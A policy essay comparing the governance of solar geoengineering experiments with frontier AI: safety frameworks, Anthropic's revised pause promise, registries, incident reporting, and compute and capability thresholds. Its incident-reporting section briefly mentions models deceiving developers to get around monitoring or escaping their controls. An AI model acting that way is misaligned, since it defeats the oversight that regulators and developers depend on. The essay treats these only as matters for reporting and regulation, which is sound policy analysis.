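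Anthropic replaced the old promise with a policy that separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still commits to delay in two situations. If it has a model able to automate most AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. Neither commitment covers the most worrying case, a close race against a careless rival. For that case, the April version adds only that Anthropic may consider pausing anyway.

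Other companies had already made similar allowances. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted them too. Two months later, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new version better organised, but objected that it set no level of assurance for its safeguards and so "isn't much of a commitment".

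Critics objected to Anthropic's change for different reasons. *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, from the US non-profit Center for AI Safety, describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which gives every company a reason to loosen further. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, another research group, thought the policy had been flawed from the start. According to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Khlaaf thought the policy dwelt on possible catastrophes and neglected harms from the chatbots people already use. On that view, restoring the old promise would not solve much.

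The Center for AI Safety returned to the subject in November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which it organised, accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI while using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. It also said that Anthropic had "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the centre was referring to the February change, and that it also alleged the company had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. More than a thousand people signed within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

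The February change can fairly be called a weakening, but it was not made "quietly", since Anthropic published the new text with a long explanation. The list of signatories is hard to interpret because it includes people who want AI development stopped and people who want it faster, who are unlikely to have all wanted a stricter promise to pause.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had since paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures could keep up. This supports the company's claim that it would still consider stopping. But nothing bound Anthropic to pause, so it can resume releases when it chooses, and outsiders cannot plan on another pause because nobody has promised one.

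### From promise to legal duty

Anthropic hoped its framework would influence legislation, and it largely succeeded. GovAI, which has no policy of its own to defend, agrees that company frameworks served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union.

The EU combines law with a voluntary code. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how to do this, including by writing and following a safety framework. Companies can decline to sign the code, as Meta announced it would, but they must then comply with the Act in another way. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission could now restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover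 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers by law to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They may not make false or misleading statements about their compliance. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

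New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks from 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that fines would reach $1 million for a first violation. Both states also require companies to report serious incidents. Illinois goes further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

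The law has thus made the procedural part of the frameworks mandatory. Developers must write a framework, publish it, follow it and, in Illinois, let someone else check that they do. They are not required to promise to pause. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic removed its promise, and the statute allows a developer to lower its standards if it explains the change.

Companies have also kept their legal compliance documents separate from their voluntary ones. Anthropic covers its statutory duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May for the same purpose, while its Preparedness Framework still covers practices that go beyond the law. This division lets a company keep its most ambitious promises in the document that regulators have the least power over.

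In one respect, however, OpenAI's legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is broader than its voluntary framework. It covers harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that the EU code requires companies to examine. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category in its voluntary framework in April 2025 and chosen to handle it elsewhere, so the EU code brought the risk back into a formal document.

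The American fines are small for companies of this size. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, and $1 million is less than one eighty-thousandth of that. A fine would probably hurt a company mainly through publicity, or by giving investors and courts an official finding that it had misled people.

### Codes with no law behind them

Geoengineering's codes have not become law in the same way. When legislatures acted, as in Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana, they mostly banned releases rather than requiring researchers to follow a procedure like Hubert's. This may be partly because there was so little existing practice to write into law. Californian legislators could require the rest of the AI companies to do what several large ones already did. Outdoor geoengineering experiments have been too few and too unpopular to provide a similar model.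 Stardust has promised a code of its own, but that code would still be voluntary.

Experience with geoengineering suggests that voluntary codes mainly influence people who already have something to lose by ignoring them. University scientists depend on grants, ethics committees and their colleagues' good opinion. The promoters of the iron-dust project off British Columbia didn't need any of these, and neither did the start-up whose balloon launches led Mexico to announce a ban.

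Voluntary frameworks in AI have a similar problem with companies that do the minimum. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, although xAI and Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments two years earlier. The grades reflect the views of reviewers selected by an advocacy group. In Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral said the method penalised companies that publish their weights and leave safety controls to the customer. Even so, signing the Seoul commitments did not guarantee that independent reviewers would find a company's practices adequate.

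Still, even without a law, outsiders can more easily tell when a company abandons its own framework than when someone abandons a code for a whole field. Hubert's code has no signatories, so nobody can be caught breaking it or withdrawing from it. Anthropic made its promise in writing, under its own name and on a known date, so when it removed the promise, journalists and critics could compare the old text with the new. A geoengineering funder could get much of the same benefit without legislation by requiring each team to publish its own commitments before an experiment and explain any later change.

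## Registries of experiments and of AI models

A registry is a maintained list in which researchers or companies record their work so that others can find out about it. A published commitment is little use to people who don't know that the experiment exists. A registry's value depends on what triggers an entry, who files it and when, what they must record, who can read it, who verifies it, and what happens to anyone who stays off the list. Geoengineering researchers have proposed several registries, but the only legal duty to report in the United States dates from the 1970s and is better suited to rainmaking. AI has newer reporting duties, though most of them cover companies or accidents rather than models.

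### Proposals for a public list

In 2013 Parson and Keith wanted a registry as part of a bargain. Governments would allow very small experiments with little extra regulation, and in return scientists would give advance notice of their plans and goals and disclose their results fully and promptly. Parson and Keith wanted governments as well as scientists to back the arrangement.

Gordon, Kumble and Livingston (2018), in *Advancing Public Climate Engineering Disclosure*, proposed a global clearinghouse for both solar geoengineering and carbon removal research. They left much of the design open but compared three ways of getting researchers to report their work. Under voluntary reporting, researchers contribute because their colleagues expect it, and someone has to compare the entries with actual activity to find out who is missing. A government can also offer an incentive, such as a tax benefit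 or access to a national laboratory. The US Department of Energy ran a register of greenhouse gas emissions this way from 1994 to 2009, giving companies credits for the reductions they registered. Mandatory reporting also covers researchers who would not otherwise report, but only in countries that adopt it, so work could move elsewhere. Gordon and colleagues thought running the clearinghouse would be too demanding for a university or non-profit, and they weren't sure the United Nations could do it either.

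The US National Academies' *Solar Geoengineering Research Governance* (2021) recommends a public registry and points to clinical trials as an example of how to enforce registration. In 2005, an international committee of medical journal editors stopped considering papers on trials unless researchers had registered them by the time they enrolled the first patient. The editors had no legal power, but academic researchers need to publish. Congress has separately required registration for many trials, including privately funded ones.

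Climate journals and funders could likewise require researchers to register geoengineering experiments. This would probably work well with university scientists but badly with a company like Stardust, which depends more on investors than on journals. The National Academies also wanted an impartial body to keep the registry, and hoped national registries might eventually feed an international one. The World Meteorological Organization set a precedent in the 1960s with its registry of weather modification projects.

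Governments have not taken even the first step towards an international registry. Jinnah and Dove recount that delegates at the 2024 UN Environment Assembly pared down a Swiss-led proposal on SRM to a much smaller text from the African Group. Under that text, the head of the UN Environment Programme would have written a report on options for a public repository of existing information, research and activity. The sponsors withdrew it before a vote, after delegates disagreed about which institutions should take part, whether to study benefits as well as risks, and whether to include social science. Nobody would have had to file anything, so the dispute was probably about what a UN list would imply rather than the burden of keeping one.

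### The American duty to report weather modification

The United States already has a register that covers solar geoengineering, although it wasn't designed for that purpose. The Weather Modification Reporting Act of 1972 applies to anyone in the country who deliberately tries to change the atmosphere. Most of them are cloud seeders, who release particles into clouds to bring rain or snow. Lawyers at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the register, have concluded that the Act also covers reflecting sunlight.

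*Weather Modification* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how operators report weather modification to NOAA. The operator files an initial report at least ten days before starting, with planned dates, environmental and safety information, and a map of the target area and of a control area for comparison. Interim and final reports give the quantities of material used and the number of days of activity in each month. The operator must file the final report within 45 days of finishing. NOAA puts the reports in a public database, and anyone who knowingly and wilfully fails to file can be fined up to $10,000.

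On paper, this requirement is close to what Parson and Keith wanted, with notice before an experiment and a report afterwards. It applies whenever the operator intends to alter the atmosphere, even if the release is only one kilogram. The rule therefore covers small experiments, but it also gives people a reason to claim a different purpose for their work.

The register has many errors and gaps. GAO examined a representative sample of 111 of the 1,084 files in the database and estimated that 78% of initial reports contained at least one error. About a third had no map. Two operators could prove they had filed reports that GAO could not find. Four of the ten states with reported activity had publicly described projects that did not appear in the database. NOAA does not look for missing reports and has never fined anyone.

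NOAA's reporting forms fit solar geoengineering especially poorly because they have hardly changed since 1974. A cloud seeder can treat one mountain range and leave the next as a control, but a stratospheric release may leave no untreated area to draw on the form's map. Only four of the 1,084 files concerned solar geoengineering, and NOAA had not labelled any of them that way. It had filed them under descriptions such as "marine boundary layer" or with no description.

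Officials who needed the information did not always know the database existed. Some staff at the Environmental Protection Agency had never heard of it when they began preparing to request information from a solar geoengineering operator. Officials in one city told GAO that they had stopped a project because they lacked information, and that they had not known about NOAA's reporting process. GAO does not name the city, but the description fits Alameda.

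### Who keeps count now

People who want to know about outdoor solar geoengineering experiments in 2026 rely mostly on private lists. SRM360, an organisation that publishes information on sunlight reflection, runs the *Outdoor Experiments Tracker*, whose May 2026 version listed fourteen projects, including cancelled and planned ones. A project qualifies if it tests equipment or releases material outdoors, is meant to advance solar geoengineering research or deployment, and uses a method that might cool the planet by at least 1°C. No one is required to report projects to the tracker, so SRM360's staff search government records, company statements, project reports and scientific papers.

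This approach finds projects whose organisers have left some public trace, but it reveals much less about what those projects involve. The tracker classifies most experiments as scientific or engineering, but it lists Stardust's as "Undisclosed", even though Chalmin reports in *Geoengineering the Stratosphere* that the company has raised $60 million to conduct outdoor stratospheric experiments.

Chalmin writes for Geoengineering Monitor, a campaign site that is critical of the technology and keeps a map of projects. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* directs readers to that map for a comprehensive list of experiments. Opponents may well be the best people to compile such a list, because they have a strong motive to find every project. But a campaign site can't be the registry keeper the National Academies wanted, one whom everyone would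 regard as impartial.

The totals vary widely. GAO cites a count by the Center for International Environmental Law, an advocacy group, of nearly 600 outdoor geoengineering trials proposed since 1971. That count covers proposals for all kinds of geoengineering, while SRM360 applies a much narrower test and NOAA's four files are individual reports from one country. All of these figures could be correct, but nobody can say what share of experiments a list has captured until people agree on what belongs in it.

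In February 2026 AGU (2026) announced a more official registry, the Solar Geoengineering Research Governance Platform, with DSG and two other non-profits, and planned to launch it in July. Researchers would disclose their plans, funding sources, public engagement and commitments to share data. Unlike the American duty, the platform would also cover modelling and laboratory work. ARIA is working to become the first institution to adopt it.

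Recording who funds the research is an improvement. *How to address solar geoengineering's transparency problem* warns that a patchwork of private donors could end up deciding who does the research, and that expertise could concentrate in a few elite institutions connected to them. But the platform is voluntary, so donors or companies that prefer privacy can stay out.

### What AI developers must file

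*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) set out the fullest plan for an AI registry. It proposed that each national government keep a database of frontier models, as governments already do for drugs, medical devices and nuclear materials. Before releasing a model, its developer would record the model's size, training computation, data, general architecture and hardware, along with its security measures and evaluation results. The developer would confirm or update the entry twice a year. Registration would not require an official to approve the model.

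McKernon and colleagues proposed fines set as a percentage of annual turnover, but they relied mainly on customers to enforce registration. Businesses using a frontier model would have to check that its developer had registered it, so an unregistered model would be hard to sell. This applies the journal editors' method to commerce. The requirement would not affect internal deployment, because developers would not have to register a model until its public release.

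The European Union's AI Act sets an earlier deadline. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has crossed, or will cross, the compute threshold at which the law presumes systemic risk. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so the Commission can receive the notice before the model has been trained. The Commission must publish a list of these models, though it may leave out trade secrets.

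The United States had something similar. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to notify the Commerce Department of planned and ongoing training of the largest models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

China's filing system mainly covers AI services offered to the Chinese public. Before launching a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The regulator publishes a list of approved services, which had 302 entries by the end of 2024. The rules don't cover models that a company uses only for its own research.

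From 1 January 2027, New York will register large frontier developers but not their models. A developer will need a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed, and can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file. A full year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers.

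EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the registration portal opened on 10 November. The public already knows who the main developers are, so it will learn little from the register, except perhaps about ownership. But the register gives officials a named person to call and makes the companies pay for the office that oversees them.

The states get more detailed information from incident reports. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York gives it 72 hours from when it knows, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred. The report includes the date, what happened, why it counts as a critical safety incident and whether the company was using the model internally. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) also has a 24-hour deadline for warning the appropriate authorities if an incident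 poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents.

The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. In California, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without anyone being hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Many near misses would therefore go unreported, although these are the events a regulator would most like to learn from.

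| Scheme | What triggers an entry | When it is due | What the public can read | Penalty for not filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US weather modification reports | Intention to change the atmosphere | 10 days before and 45 days after | The reports | Up to $10,000 |
| Proposal by McKernon and colleagues | A model beyond the 2024 generation | Before public release | Only what is not sensitive | A share of turnover |
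| EU notification | Training computation | Within two weeks of knowing | A list of models | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China's filing | A public service that could influence opinion | Before launch | A list of services | Warning or suspension |
| New York registration | A large developer active in the state | 1 January 2027, then every two years | A list of companies | $1,000 a day |
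| Incident reports | A critical safety incident | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | Anonymised yearly summaries | Up to $1 million for a first violation |

### A kilogram of particles and a training run

Suppose an American university team plans to release a kilogram of reflective particles from a balloon on 20 June, in a state that allows it. The team must file a report with NOAA by 10 June. Anyone who finds the report can see who is responsible, where the balloon will fly and what safety information the team has supplied. The team must also report how much material it used by 4 August. The forms have no place for scientific results, such as whether the particles behaved as expected. If the team also used the new voluntary platform, it would disclose its funders, its public engagement and its plans for sharing data.

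If the team filed no report, an outsider could not discover the experiment by detecting the particles, because a kilogram is far too little to stand out in the stratosphere. They would have to look for other records. The team probably needed a grant and perhaps a state permit, may have told aviation authorities about the balloon, and will want to publish. GAO found missing cloud-seeding reports in a similar way, by comparing NOAA's database with state websites and operators' emails. NOAA learned of one unreported solar geoengineering operator from outside sources, then asked it to report retroactively.

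Suppose a large Californian developer starts a training run in March, lets its staff use the model from June and releases it in September. If the company intends to sell the model in Europe, the Commission should know about it by March. New York would list the company but receive no new registration for the model. California and New York would both receive confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, so their officials might read about the model during the summer. The American public would have no public record of the model before September unless the company chose to announce it. Under McKernon and colleagues' proposed scheme, the government would learn the model's size and training computation by the release date but might keep much of the entry confidential.

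A missing entry is harder to detect for an AI model than for the balloon. Satellite photographs show data centres, and company accounts and power contracts give some idea of how many chips are running. But the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and the building looks the same either way. Cloud providers and chip suppliers know more but have little reason to tell the public. A researcher could compare the EU list with the models on sale and ask why a powerful one was missing, but only after the model's release. If a model never leaves the company, outsiders depend on leaks, whistleblowers or accidents such as the Hugging Face break-in to learn about it.

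### Protest, trade secrets and false assurance

Some geoengineers, including the Alameda team, fear that advance notice mainly helps their opponents, and Talati observes that publicly visible experiments have met strong pushback. Defenders of disclosure rightly reply that secrecy made things worse in Alameda. But the teams behind SPICE and SCoPEx announced their plans well in advance and still cancelled their outdoor tests, partly because of problems with public engagement.

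People living near an experiment are entitled to object before it happens, even if some of them will. That is a better argument for a registry than protecting researchers from opposition, which a registry can't guarantee. In return, scientists could reasonably ask for the clear right Parson and Keith proposed to proceed with very small experiments once they have disclosed them. Neither NOAA's register nor the new voluntary platform gives them that right.

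Companies worry more about trade secrets. Gordon and colleagues accepted that many would not want to reveal their structure, activities or progress to competitors. They suggested giving firms public seed money, or letting them bid for government contracts, on condition that they supplied data. This might appeal to a geoengineering start-up, but probably less to frontier AI companies, which have plenty of other money.

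AI disclosure rules usually let officials read what the public can't. New York exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law, and from 2028 its oversight office will publish only anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes passing the confidential reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of how a model escaped its controls might help somebody reproduce the escape. But New York also withholds the number of reports each company has filed. Publishing that number would reveal very little and would let outsiders notice a company that never reports anything.

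Confidential filing also leaves all the checking to the state. Outsiders found many of the faults in NOAA's register because they could read it. If a developer sends New York a vague or incomplete summary, only the oversight office can object. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported in September that the office had only just found its first full-time employee.

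The last objection is that a registry can make unsupervised work look supervised. NOAA's registry has more than a thousand files and is backed by a federal statute, so a visitor might assume that someone had judged the projects safe. No one had, and NOAA asked GAO to make clear that the agency oversees the reporting of weather modification, not the activities themselves. A company could likewise mention its New York registration in a way that sounds like approval, although it has only submitted its details.

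GAO recommended improving the register with written guidance for the staff who review reports, clearer instructions that cover solar geoengineering, and regular contact with operators and local officials. NOAA agreed to all three recommendations. However, its officials had repeatedly complained of a lack of resources, and cuts to staff and technology funding had already delayed a plan to make the database searchable by location.

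## Thresholds for forcing, computing power and capability

NOAA requires the same kind of report whether an operator releases a kilogram of particles or seeds clouds over a mountain range all winter. Parson and Keith wanted the rules to depend on an experiment's size, so they had to put numbers on "small" and "large". Legislators regulating AI had a similar problem and chose the amount of computation used to train a model as their measure. AI companies base many of their safeguards on what a model can do, which is closer to the danger but much harder to determine.

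### Two limits with a gap between them

Parson and Keith published their proposed thresholds in the journal *Science* in March 2013, hoping to break a stalemate. Some campaigners wanted strict control of all field research, however small. Many scientists thought existing rules were enough, though they said so quietly. Parson and Keith's proposed bargain also required scientists to accept government authority and a moratorium on large experiments.

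Both limits use radiative forcing averaged over the whole Earth and over a year. Suppose an experiment reflects an extra 1 W/m² over an area the size of Spain for nine hours. That is about a thousandth of the Earth's surface for about a thousandth of a year, so the global annual average is about 10⁻⁶ W/m², Parson and Keith's lower limit.

Research below the lower limit could proceed under light conditions. Scientists would go through normal scientific review, obey existing environmental and safety rules, give notice of their plans and publish their results. They would also follow agreed best-practice rules wherever they worked, so that nobody gained by moving to a country with lax rules. Parson and Keith chose a limit this low because experiments of that size disturb the environment less than many ordinary commercial activities. They compared such experiments with single aircraft flights,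 fish farms and sewage outfalls. If governments regulated the experiments heavily but not the flights, scientists would have a reason to disguise the purpose of their work.

Scientists would declare that experiments above the upper limit of 0.01 W/m² served no present scientific purpose, and governments would promise not to conduct, fund or allow them. Parson explained in Legal Planet's *Climate engineering* that this limit is about the smallest change detectable by monitoring the climate for a decade or so, and roughly a hundredth of the forcing people have already caused. Parson and Keith did not set an end date for the moratorium. They thought it should last long enough to reassure people that small experiments would not slide into deployment, but they opposed a permanent ban because the world might one day need the technology.

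The upper limit is 10,000 times the lower one, and Parson and Keith made no proposal for experiments in between. They thought the two ends needed rules most urgently. They also expected experiments in the middle range to add little scientific value and therefore to be unlikely soon.

A year later, Keith helped run a workshop at Harvard where scientists described field experiments they thought worth doing. *Field experiments on solar geoengineering* (Keith, Duren and MacMartin, 2014) multiplied each experiment's local forcing by its area, duration and number of repetitions to get its total energy. A forcing of 1 W/m² over the whole planet for a year is about 1.6 × 10²² joules. Dividing each experiment's energy by that figure gives its forcing in Parson and Keith's terms. The results are rough, and most use the top of the estimated range.

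| Experiment | Global annual average forcing (W/m²) | Place in the 2013 scheme |
|---|---|---|
| SCoPEx balloon | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Below the lower limit |
| Seeding thin ice clouds from aircraft | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | Below the lower limit |
| Cloud brightening from the coast | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | Below the lower limit |
| Cloud brightening from one ship | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | In the gap |
| Release of 500 tonnes of sulphur from aircraft | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | In the gap |
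| Cloud brightening from several ships | 5 × 10⁻³ | In the gap |
| Ten-year test of the climate's response | 0.5 | Above the upper limit |

Three of the seven experiments fall in the gap. The one with several ships comes from an article published in 2012, so some scientists were already interested in the middle range when Parson and Keith wrote. No one has attempted anything like the two larger ones, and the forecast about what people would do has held up. But if small experiments succeeded, scientists would probably want to move into the middle range next, and the 2013 scheme would give officials no guidance.

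Global averages also hide local effects. The single ship in the table could produce a forcing of up to 50 W/m² over 100 km² of sea for weeks at a time. Keith and colleagues acknowledge that total energy does not measure local impacts, and that cloud brightening would have much larger local impacts than a stratospheric experiment. A limit meant to protect people near an experiment would therefore need a different unit.

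### How far below the limit one balloon flight would fall

SCoPEx, the Harvard experiment cancelled in 2024, is a good worked example because its planners published the mass of material they planned to release. According to the Keutsch Group, the laboratory behind it, each flight would have released between 100 g and 2 kg of particles at an altitude of about 20 km.

The other number needed is the forcing from a tonne of material. For their ten-year climate test, Keith and colleagues assumed that injecting a million tonnes of sulphur a year would produce 0.5 W/m². If the effect is proportional to the mass, then:

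- One tonne of sulphur produces 0.5 ÷ 1,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ W/m².
- Two kilograms, or 0.002 tonnes, produce 5 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.002 = 10⁻⁹ W/m².
- The lower limit is 10⁻⁶ W/m², so the flight falls below it by a factor of 1,000.

A flight releasing only 100 g would be 20,000 times below the limit.

This calculation treats the whole load as sulphur. The team planned to release calcium carbonate and named sulphate as a possible later choice. Sulphuric acid is about a third sulphur by weight, so two kilograms of it would have less effect than calculated. Small releases may also form particles of a different size from those in a large programme, which would change how much light they reflect. Because the margin is a factor of 1,000, a tenfold error would not put the flight over the limit.

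By the same arithmetic, a stratospheric programme would reach the lower limit at about two tonnes of sulphur a year and the upper limit at about 20,000 tonnes. Reaching even the lower limit would take 1,000 SCoPEx flights in one year, each carrying the maximum load.

### Risks that have no unit

Clive Hamilton, an Australian professor of public ethics, objected in *Geoengineering* (2013) that such arithmetic leaves out the most important risks, which "cannot be measured in Wm⁻²". He was mainly worried about lock-in. Once scientists, companies and politicians have a stake in a technology, they may play down its dangers, and the work becomes difficult to stop. He was also worried about moral hazard.

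Hamilton also pointed out that the limits apply to one project at a time. Each experiment might stay below 10⁻⁶ W/m², but a few together could still change the politics of the field. Society has most influence over a technology before it becomes entrenched, so Hamilton wanted governance in place before research began, with developing countries having a say in it.

Parson and Keith could reply that scientists should first learn the facts and leave the politics to others. Hamilton thinks this separation is impossible, since somebody has to decide what to study, who pays and what to report. Climate scientists mostly avoided geoengineering before 2006 because they feared how politicians might use the results.

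Hamilton unfairly describes the proposal as self-regulation for small experiments and refers to an "unregulated zone". Parson and Keith said that scientific self-regulation was insufficient and wanted governments to enforce the conditions. But Hamilton's main objection still holds, and events have supported it. In 2021 the SCoPEx team planned a flight in Sweden to test the balloon's equipment without releasing any particles. The flight would have caused no forcing, but the project's advisory committee still recommended suspending it until there had been more public engagement.

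A regulator could limit the accumulated physical effects of experiments by setting an annual cap on their combined forcing. The accumulated political effects are harder to limit because nobody, including Hamilton, has a measure of lock-in. A forcing limit can establish that an experiment is physically trivial, but somebody would still have to judge whether the research programme behind it was a good idea.

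An earlier scheme had left more room for that judgement. The Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative, or SRMGI, was a partnership between the Royal Society, the Academy of Sciences for the Developing World and the Environmental Defense Fund, a US non-profit. At its conference in March 2011, participants sorted research into five categories:

1. Computer and desk studies, with no possible environmental impact.
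2. Laboratory work, and observation of natural events such as volcanic eruptions.
3. Small field trials, whose effects might be measurable locally but would be insignificant on a larger scale.
4. Medium and large field trials with significant effects, either within one country or across borders.
5. Deployment, with significant effects on the regional or global climate for more than a year.

The first two categories cover work with negligible direct risk, and a SCoPEx flight would belong in the third. SRMGI warned that the list was not a road map, and that few if any participants wanted to reach the fifth category. It also listed factors other than physical size that affect whether people accept an experiment, including who pays for it, what it is for and whether its effects are reversible. People might react differently to a university's test than to an identical one by an oil company.

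However, the participants did not define the boundaries. SRMGI thought science alone could not settle them and that a wider discussion should come first. It did suggest building a safety margin into the limit for small trials, in case several overlapped. In 2010, countries had likewise exempted "small scale" studies from their call for restraint under the Convention on Biological Diversity without defining the term. An official could have applied Parson and Keith's numbers, but those numbers left out most of what SRMGI had listed.

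Scientists are still working on the question. *Defining Scales of Field Studies and Experiments to Assess Marine Cloud Brightening* (Doherty, Diamond and colleagues, March 2026) returns to it for marine cloud brightening, the method whose local effects a global average describes least well.

### Counting the arithmetic in a training run

Compute thresholds are the nearest thing in AI law to Parson and Keith's limits. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure.

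These thresholds restrict developers less than the geoengineering limits would restrict researchers. They trigger duties such as notification, testing and published safety frameworks, but neither the EU nor the two states have set a level of computation above which training must stop. In the EU, a developer can try to show that a model above 10²⁵ operations does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as how many businesses use it. California reserves its most demanding duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they would not apply to a small company with a very capable model.

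Developers can estimate the training computation for a large language model with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, with about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

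Meta published the necessary figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The model's training compute is nearly four times the European threshold but only 38% of the American one. Meta's figure is also 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta could have done this calculation before training began, because a company chooses the size of the network and the amount of data in advance.

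Some newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only that fraction. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, 37 billion parameters give about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold. Counting all 671 billion would wrongly put the model at almost six times the threshold.

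### The same ability for less computing

DeepSeek's V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and used less than a tenth of the computation, but DeepSeek reported that it did better on most of the benchmarks the company ran. A fixed computing threshold therefore covered the older model but did not cover a newer one that was at least similarly capable.

The computation needed for a given ability falls as developers find better designs, data and training methods. If efficiency triples every year, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ in a year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two. That rate is close to the best-known estimate, from a study of models from 2012 to 2023. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which would reduce 10²⁵ FLOP to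 1.25 × 10²⁴ in two years. The paper's uncertainty range was five to fourteen months, so the two-year figure could be anywhere between about 4 × 10²³ and 3 × 10²⁴.

A single yearly rate is also a simplification. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the gain came from methods that help more as training runs get larger, and that small models had improved considerably less than the average suggested. A regulator who lowered the threshold by a factor of three each year might therefore regulate many small models that were not dangerous.

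Legislators expected the thresholds to need revision. The European Commission can amend its threshold, and California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the state's definitions every year from 2027. It is less clear whether regulators should raise or lower them. To follow only the few most advanced models, a regulator has to raise the threshold as companies build larger data centres. A regulator who wants to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability has to lower it as efficiency improves, and will have to cover a growing number of developers. Parson and Keith's limits don't have this problem, because a tonne of sulphur will reflect about as much sunlight in 2030 as it did in 2013.

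Openly published models show how fast an ability can spread. In 2025 tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), these models were six to ten months behind frontier models in hacking ability, and AISI says the gap has since narrowed. It cautions that this comparison may not hold for the larger jumps that some closed models made later.

Computation after the first stage of training makes the total even less informative. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks repeatedly, and a formula based on the original training text leaves out the computation this takes. California counts that computation towards its threshold, but none of the three laws counts the computation used when customers run the finished model.

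The computation used to run a model can make a large difference. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens on a simulated attack, and their scores were still rising at that limit. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B needs about two operations per parameter to process a token, so 100 million tokens would take roughly 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. This is about two millionths of the computation used to train it. That is far too little to affect whether a model crosses any training threshold, but it could determine whether an attack succeeds.

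### Defining a dangerous ability

A capability threshold avoids the drift because it is defined by the danger itself. A model that can do the dangerous thing crosses the threshold, however little computation it took to train.

The company or other body setting the threshold first works out how a model could contribute to serious harm and at what point its help would make that harm much more likely. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems. It also reaches the threshold if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. These definitions leave a good deal to judgement, since OpenAI has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended they must be.

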